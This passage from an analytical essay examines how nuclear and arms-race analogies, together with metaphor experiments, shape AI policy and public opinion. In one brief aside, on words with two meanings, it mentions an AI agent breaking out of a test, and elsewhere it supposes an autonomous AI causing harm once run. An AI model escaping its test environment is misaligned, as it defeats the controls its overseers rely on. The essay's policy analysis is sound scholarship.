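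The analogy clearly shaped this proposal, because its supporters named the IAEA and borrowed its functions. Governments have not created such an agency, so the analogy hasn't led to a policy. It may also have served as a justification. OpenAI's version would have put strict controls on future superintelligence but not on less capable models, including those the company was selling at the time. OpenAI therefore had reason to like the proposal even without the analogy, though that doesn't make the proposal insincere or wrong.

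### Deterrence by sabotage

Under mutual assured destruction, a country doesn't launch a nuclear attack because its enemy could still destroy it in return. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, describes an AI version of this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country came close to building a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project with spies or hackers or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since every country would expect this, none would try to build such a system.

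Hendrycks and his co-authors deny advocating such attacks. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, as analysts of nuclear deterrence did during the Cold War. But they also suggest ways to keep the situation stable, so their account is partly a recommendation.

The two kinds of deterrence differ in timing. A country can wait for a nuclear attack before it retaliates, and the attack would be hard to mistake for anything else. To stop a superintelligence, it would have to act before the project succeeded, based on a guess about how close its rival was. If it guessed wrong, it would have attacked a rival doing ordinary research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that this second kind of deterrence risks military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and the situation would be dangerously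 unstable. Better protection against hackers could therefore make war more likely.

As Hatz says, the nuclear comparison has provided a vocabulary here. It also makes the difference in timing easy to describe. The name is less helpful because it suggests a stability that the AI version may not have.

### Can talk of a race start one?

The comparison with the Cold War arms race is even more common than proposals for an agency. Gulf News' *Who controls AI rules?* describes the reasoning behind it: neither America nor China can slow down, because the other might get ahead, and each company thinks the same about its competitors.

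Hatz found that researchers mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general technology and not a weapon. Many do accept it for military AI.

*Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) explains why the term "arms race" is so powerful. Stone grouped 685 metaphors from a linguistic database and compared the groups with 82 studies of political language, which gave him 49 frames. "Arms race" combines two of them, race and war. A race has a finish line and rewards speed, which makes safety checks look like delays, while a war adds an enemy whose gains are our losses. Stone points out that a race normally has rules too, so the frame could also encourage responsible behaviour, but in an arms race there may be nobody to enforce them. His account is plausible, but he argues from the meaning of the words and doesn't measure how anyone reacts to them.

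In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race existed, because it could start one. Whether they are right depends on what each country wants. Suppose two countries each decide whether to develop AI slowly and safely or to race, and one of them values the outcomes like this:

| Its choice | If the other goes slowly | If the other races |
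|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a country values the outcomes at 4 if both countries go slowly, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it goes slowly alone. If p is the probability that the other country will go slowly, then going slowly is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Going slowly is better only if p is above two thirds. A government that put p at 80% would go slowly, but a year of speeches about a race might lower its estimate to 60%, and then it would race. The other country would see this and race too, so talk of a race would have caused one.

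Now suppose that racing against a slow rival is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner gains enormous power. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would race even if they trusted each other completely, so a change of language would achieve little without an enforceable agreement. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning therefore matters most when governments would prefer shared restraint to winning.

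In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap", saying that the Soviet Union was getting ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few and that America was well ahead. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then built more than America had. The false belief in a gap probably helped start a real race, although the US Air Force wanted the missiles anyway and the Soviet Union had its own reasons, such as its humiliation over Cuba in 1962.

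### The race in official plans

The Trump administration called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. The plan promised fewer regulations and faster permits for data centres. Belief in a race may have motivated some of this, but the administration was also cutting regulation in industries where nobody spoke of a race, such as coal. It would probably have wanted fewer rules for AI anyway, so the race was more likely a justification for deregulating AI than the reason for it.

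Khong's question about rejected options also applies to the idea of a race with China. A government that believed it was in such a race would presumably keep its best equipment from China. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a quarter of the money. Supporters argued that this would keep China dependent on American technology, so the decision can still fit the idea of a race. But if that idea fits both selling the chips and banning them, it can't explain why the government chose to sell them, just as the Munich analogy couldn't explain Johnson's restraint.

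Companies use the frame in similar ways. In March 2025 OpenAI told the American government that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American ones had to respect copyright. Newspapers and authors were already suing OpenAI over its training data, so it had a strong reason to want that rule changed whether or not there was a race. According to Gulf News, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls AI an "infinite game" with no finish line, but also says that China is only "nanoseconds" behind America. He uses both claims to warn against strict limits on exports of chips, which Nvidia sells.

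In November 2025 a presidential order launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and compared its urgency with that of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy, which runs the programme, already owned some of the world's fastest computers, as well as Los Alamos and other laboratories that grew out of the Manhattan Project. These assets are enough to explain why the department got the job, so the analogy may not have influenced that choice.

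This shows only that public statements by officials and executives are weak evidence of what their belief in the race caused. They may still believe in it, since people can sincerely hold a belief that also suits them.

### Restraint from the same history

The economist Kaushik Basu draws the opposite lesson from nuclear history in a September 2026 column in Mint. He points out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them. Restraint came after the Soviet Union and others had built their own. He concludes that the United States should seek an agreement with China, and that even without one it has no reason to develop AI at full speed.

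Basu is right about 1945, but America kept its nuclear monopoly for four more years and didn't use the bomb again, even when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Once both superpowers had the bomb, they came close to nuclear war over Cuba. Rivalry may have made both sides more cautious, but it also gave them more chances to make a disastrous mistake.

A larger problem is that the superpowers held back only from using nuclear weapons. They kept building them, and had tens of thousands by the 1980s. Restraint in use can be enough for a bomb, which does nothing until somebody fires it, but an autonomous AI could cause harm as soon as somebody built and ran it. Fear of retaliation would also restrain only the AI's owners, which would help only if they controlled it. Basu's argument is therefore much stronger for AI that obeys its owners.

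He also treats competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. If countries face the same dilemma, China would not slow down just because America did. Slowing down might still be wise for America if going faster mainly increased the danger to America itself.

Earlier in the column, Basu retells Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that expects a friendly pat every morning until the farmer wrings its neck. He says he shares Russell's doubts about predicting the future from the past. Those doubts apply to his own argument, which uses a single nuclear history to predict how countries with AI will behave, and to everyone else who uses that history to predict how a race would end.

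### What policymakers say in interviews

Interviews can reveal more than speeches about how officials think. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, which advises the state on AI, five before the council published its plan in July 2026 and the other four afterward. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and the researchers kept the speakers anonymous. They then sorted the responses under 13 headings, one of which was reasoning by analogy with other technologies, institutions or areas of policy.

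They don't report how often anyone reasoned this way, and none of the remarks they quote mentions nuclear weapons. One member said that AI "reminds me a lot of the broadband conversation we had 10 years ago". The broadband debate was largely about people who couldn't get or afford a fast connection. Several members worried about unequal access to AI, and the plan includes training and access to computing power. This match between analogy and policy is one of the things Khong looked for.

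The race frame also appears in another member's remark that "the first states to organize are the ones who are going to win." Gaikwad and colleagues count competition as one of four reasons members gave for the form of the plan. The others were that AI was coming anyway, that its future was uncertain, and that people had to trust the state. Together, these reasons favoured measures the state could adopt quickly, such as lists of the AI systems it uses, over slower ones, such as a legal right to challenge an AI system's decision.

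This is closer to evidence of cause than anything in the national debate, because the members were explaining a decision they had taken part in. But both remarks come from interviews held after the plan came out, so the members may have been recalling their reasons or justifying what the council had already done. Interviewing the same people before and after would have helped to show which.

The council also had simpler ways to choose a policy. One member described asking which other states had already tried something, and lists of AI systems appear in reports from Oklahoma and Texas as well. A state can copy its neighbour's AI policy without an analogy to another technology. The evidence comes from nine advisers in one state, so it doesn't show how common this is, but an official who compares AI to broadband may have taken the policy from another state.

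### Words with two meanings

Justification doesn't have to be deliberate. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) study words that have a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one. An engineer may use "agent" for a program that repeatedly produces text and uses tools until it reaches a stopping point, while most other people think of an agent as having intentions and possibly being responsible for what it does. A company can use the richer meaning in its advertisements and fall back on the narrow one when criticized. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting" and stress that it can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because funders and journalists reward the more exciting word.

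The practice dates back to the start of the field. According to LaCroix and colleagues, John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract attention and money for a summer workshop.

They don't measure whether such words have changed any law, and some of their examples are less clear-cut than they suggest. An AI agent that breaks out of a test, for example, is closer to the everyday meaning of "agent" than a simple loop of text is. Still, their idea applies well to "arms race", which they don't discuss. The term can mean narrowly that rival countries are building weapons against each other, or loosely any hard competition. A politician who wants money for data centres can call AI an arms race and let voters imagine missiles, then tell a critic that he meant only competition between companies.

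Foreign governments hear the phrase too, and they can't easily tell which meaning he intended. A Chinese official who reads a plan called *Winning the Race* would be safest taking the title seriously. In the two-country example, that could lower the official's estimate of the chance of American restraint below two thirds. The phrase might then justify a policy that officials in Washington had already chosen, while causing Beijing to adopt a new one.

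## Whether analogies change people's judgements: the experiments

Experiments can test whether an analogy changes people's judgements. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give every group the same facts, and change only the metaphor. If the groups then favour different policies, the metaphor is the likely cause. This comparison isn't possible with a speech, because nobody knows what the audience would have thought without the analogy. The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime, and psychologists disagree about what they show.

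### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, asked 485 students at two Californian universities how the imaginary city of Addison should reduce crime. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and the rest read that it was a "virus infecting" the city. Both groups saw the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 to over 500 in three years.

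The students answered in their own words. Two people who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and harsher sentences, and reform, such as better schools and less poverty. Among students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The metaphor made a difference of 18 percentage points, but most students in both groups wanted enforcement.

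When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked participants which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% named the metaphor. Most named the statistics, which were the same for everyone. If officials are no better at noticing such influences, interviews about their reasons will miss some of these influences.

In another experiment, 253 American adults read reports that differed by a single word, "beast" or "virus". Enforcement was the choice of 71% of those who read "beast" and 54% of those who read "virus". But nearly a third of the answers asked only for more police, who can prevent crime as well as punish it. When the researchers reclassified the answers using each participant's own description of a police officer's job, the figures fell to 59% and 37%. The Institute for Law & AI says in its review of AI metaphors that law-and-order policies won a majority even when crime was described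 as a virus. This is true of the students, but not of the adults after the reclassification.

The effect also appeared when people chose from a list. When 178 participants could each pick one aspect of Addison to investigate, 40% of the beast group picked the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group.

Two variations of the experiment produced no effect. In one, people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word, and about 64% of both groups chose enforcement. In the other, the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor affects how people interpret what they read next. For example, the report said that the city's "defense systems have weakened", which could describe either an animal attack or an infection.

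They also compared the metaphor's effect with political differences. Changing the one-word metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 points in two of the online experiments, more than the 8-point difference between Republicans and everyone else.

### Another team finds no effect

Thibodeau and Boroditsky published more experiments in 2013, this time asking people to choose among ready-made policies. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, they reported that the metaphors influenced even people who couldn't remember which one they had read.

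Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) followed this up in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* with four experiments, one with 253 people in the Netherlands and three with 259, 252 and 1,026 people in the United States. They added a version that simply called crime a "problem", and others that left out phrases like "defense systems" that might reinforce the metaphor. Participants ranked five policies and got one point for each enforcement policy in their top two, so scores ran from 0 to 2.

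The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments. In the largest, the average score was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Removing the supporting phrases made no difference either.

Scores did rise after people read the report, from an average of 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American experiment. Steen and colleagues suggest that reading about crime makes people favour enforcement whatever the metaphor. But the question before the report was about the country's top ten cities, and the question after it was about Addison, where crime was rising fast. People may have thought that a city in crisis needed more police. The American scores also don't show an overall preference for enforcement, because three of the five policies counted as enforcement and someone who picked two at random would score 1.2 on average.

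The original researchers replied a year later in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015). They traced the disagreement to one of the five policies, developing neighbourhood watch programmes and doing more community outreach, which both teams had counted as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated it 59 in 2011, but a new group of 242 people rated it 37 in 2014.

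Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore moved the policy to the reform side. They combined 350 of the participants in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with 526 of their own, and found that 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group put an enforcement policy first. Under the old classification, the virus group had appeared to favour enforcement more than the beast group did, the opposite of the 2011 result.

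Reclassifying answers after seeing the results is risky, although the separate ratings give a good reason for it here. The unclassified answers also only partly fit the theory's prediction. Neighbourhood watch was the first choice of 32% of the virus group and 20% of the beast group. But the beast group was somewhat more likely to choose welfare and jobs programmes (24% against 18%), which everyone counts as reform.

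To avoid the disputed policy, Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran another experiment in which 521 people chose between street patrols and better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of the beast group and 53.4% of the virus group. They reported a statistically significant effect, but their test was whether more than half of all the answers fitted the metaphor. The direct difference between the two groups was 7.6 points, with a margin of error of about 8.5, so chance could explain it. In the same experiment, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap about three times as large as the one between the metaphor groups.

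They also objected that "problem" is not a neutral word. When 248 people rated how severe each description made crime seem, "problem" scored 58 out of 100, while "beast" and "virus" scored about 80 and 78. This is a fair objection to the comparison with "problem", but it doesn't explain why Steen and colleagues found no difference between "beast" and "virus".

The size of the experiments may explain it. An experiment needs about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point difference, and about 1,570 to have the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Steen and colleagues' largest experiment had roughly 350 people for each metaphor, which gave it only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a 5-point difference. It was good evidence against an effect as large as the one in 2011, but weak evidence against a small one. The two teams' results are compatible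 with an effect of around 5 points or with no effect.

### Other political metaphors

Researchers have also studied metaphors for subjects other than crime. In *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019) combined 91 studies of political metaphors, with 34,783 participants in total. They included dissertations and conference papers as well as published articles, because journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. On average, metaphorical descriptions shifted people's beliefs and attitudes more than literal descriptions did.

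The effect was larger for what Brugman and colleagues call metaphorical concepts than for metaphorical words. One study of metaphorical words tested whether describing the euro crisis as a war, with countries "under fire" and "losing ground", reduced support for the European Union. A news story can use a metaphorical concept without any such words. For example, it can treat an election as a contest just by reporting who is ahead in the polls.

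A newspaper can likewise treat AI as a race without using the word, just by reporting how many chips America and China have and whose models score higher. If concepts matter more than words, politicians who stopped saying "race" but kept quoting these figures would change little.

However, changing a concept usually changes the information too. A story about polls contains different facts from a story about the candidates' tax plans, and readers may respond to those facts without thinking of a contest. Brugman and colleagues decided whether a concept was metaphorical by looking up the name researchers had given it. A "game frame" counted because a game is literally a sport or pastime, whether or not any participant thought of one. Metaphor may therefore not explain all of the larger effect.

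Whether researchers look for metaphorical words or for concepts can also change what they find in real speeches. The linguist George Lakoff argues that conservatives think of government as a strict father and liberals think of it as a nurturing parent. Brugman and colleagues describe a study that tested for both metaphors in speeches by Barack Obama and George W. Bush. The two presidents used the nurturing parent about equally often when researchers counted metaphorical words, but Obama used it more when they looked for ideas such as kindness and working together.

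An average over 91 studies makes it likely that some metaphors affect political opinions, but we can't use it to predict the effect of any particular metaphor. "Beast" and "virus" may still have very little effect.

### What Americans compare AI to

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for their own metaphors. They recruited 12,933 people online between May 2023 and August 2024, about 1,000 in each of twelve months, and matched them closely to the national population by sex, age, education and ethnicity. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like…" and gave a reason. The researchers blocked copying and pasting, and removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's. The final sample had 11,790 answers.

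A computer program grouped answers with similar meanings into 50 clusters, and the researchers merged these by hand into 20 common metaphors. They include a tool, a brain, a god, a thief and a "synthesizer", which combines answers about stringing ideas together with answers about a chef mixing ingredients. About 90% of the answers fitted one of the 20 metaphors.

Cheng and colleagues also used language models to score each answer. The human-likeness score was based on a model's estimate of whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counts as making it sound human. Other scores measured how warm and how competent the answer made AI sound. Over the period, the human-likeness score rose by 34% and the warmth score by 41%. Chatbots also improved a good deal during these months, so the increases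 may partly reflect changes in the product as well as in how people saw it.

After giving their metaphor, participants answered questions about whether they trusted AI and intended to use it. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to be more positive, and people who compared it to a thief tended to be less positive. Together, the metaphors and the scores accounted for 21% of the variation in trust and 18% of the variation in willingness to use AI. Cheng and colleagues call this a strong relationship, but it leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained.

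This correlation doesn't show that the metaphors caused the attitudes. An illustrator who believes that an image generator copied her work may distrust AI and call it a thief because of that belief, and a kinder metaphor would not change it. Women in the survey were more likely than men to describe AI in human terms, but women generally trust AI less. So making AI sound human is not a reliable way to make people trust it.

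The survey asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, which invites answers like "a brain" or "a tool". Someone who expects the owners of AI to become a new aristocracy might give either answer, because that fear is about who owns AI, not how it works. The survey is therefore a good guide to how Americans pictured AI in 2023 and 2024, but a much weaker one to what they thought it would do to society.

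Cheng and colleagues cite the crime experiments as evidence that metaphors matter, and write that the virus metaphor led people to endorse rehabilitation over punishment. That claim overstates the evidence. More than half of the students who read the virus metaphor still chose enforcement, and the effect was much smaller or absent in the later experiments.

### Testing descriptions of AI

Neither the crime experiments nor the survey can show whether calling AI a "species" instead of a "product" makes people more afraid of it or more willing to regulate it. Testing that would take an experiment that randomly assigned participants different descriptions of AI. Other researchers may have run one, and the dispute over the crime experiments suggests how to judge its results.

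An experiment comparing four descriptions of AI, such as a tool, an agent, a product and a rival species, would need more than 6,000 participants to reliably detect differences of 5 points. A study with 50 people for each description could easily miss a real effect. It might also find a large difference by chance and then attract far more attention than it deserved.

The researchers would also have to decide in advance which policies fit which description. Licensing, for example, might suit both a dangerous product and a dangerous animal. If they decided this after seeing the answers, they could repeat the crime researchers' argument over neighbourhood watch. A neutral description would also be hard to find. "Software" sounds less alarming than "species", so a difference in people's answers might come from alarm rather than from anything they know about competing species.

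Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that descriptions of AI systems affect how people understand them and "the roles we allow them to occupy in society". They point out that even an ordinary verb can matter, since writing that ChatGPT "says" Paris is the capital of France makes it sound like a speaker with intentions. This is plausible, but their paper reviews other people's work and doesn't measure the size of the effect.

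Their review also gives a reason to expect descriptions to matter less. People readily see minds in things that behave in certain ways, whatever those things are called. In a classic experiment, people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and saw characters who chased, fought and feared each other. Users of ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot, credited it with understanding and empathy. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may therefore have formed an impression of it that one word in a news story won't change.

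### From one word to a developed analogy

None of these experiments tests whether comparing AI to feudalism or to competing species changes anyone's views. There are several reasons to be careful about applying their results to such comparisons.

The online participants in 2011 read only one paragraph, in a study that took five or six minutes, and nobody checked whether they still held the same opinion a week later. Thibodeau and Boroditsky point out that politicians and journalists repeat and extend their metaphors, which may produce larger shifts. Real metaphors may also be more extreme. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that analyses of actual political language typically deal with more negative and extreme metaphors than experiments do. But in a real debate people also hear the other side's metaphors, and the effects may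 partly cancel out.

What people already know about AI could weaken or strengthen a metaphor's effect. In the 2011 study, metaphors had no effect when they came at the end of the report. Most people have already heard a lot about AI before they hear a new metaphor for it, so the metaphor may have little effect. However, Steen and colleagues mention a theory that metaphors affect people only when they need them to understand the subject. Most people understand burglary without thinking of a beast, but few understand how a large AI model works, so a metaphor might have more influence on people's views of AI.

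The participants were students and members of the public, not policymakers. An official who works on AI for months, like the advisers in North Carolina, has more time to notice where a comparison fails, but can still be influenced by it. According to Steen and colleagues, some studies find that frames mainly influence people who know little about politics, while others find that frames influence only people with some political knowledge.

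The most important difference is that a developed analogy openly uses the comparison as its argument. In the crime experiments, few people thought the metaphor had influenced them, even though most of those asked in the later experiments could remember it. Readers of Millidge's essay, by contrast, know that he is comparing humans to aristocrats and can object, as one did, that many aristocrats stayed rich. Such an analogy might be more persuasive than a single word because it gives reasons, or less persuasive because readers can dispute them.

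An experiment could test this. One group would read Millidge's argument, including the comparison to aristocrats. A second would read the same forecast and the same economic reasons, such as leaking profits and powerful managers, with no mention of history. A third would read the full argument and the objection that AI entrepreneurs, unlike industrialists, could be copied. If the first two groups ended up equally worried, the comparison to aristocrats would have added nothing to the economic reasons. If the third group was much less worried than the first, that would be a sign that people weigh an analogy as an argument and don't just respond to its imagery.
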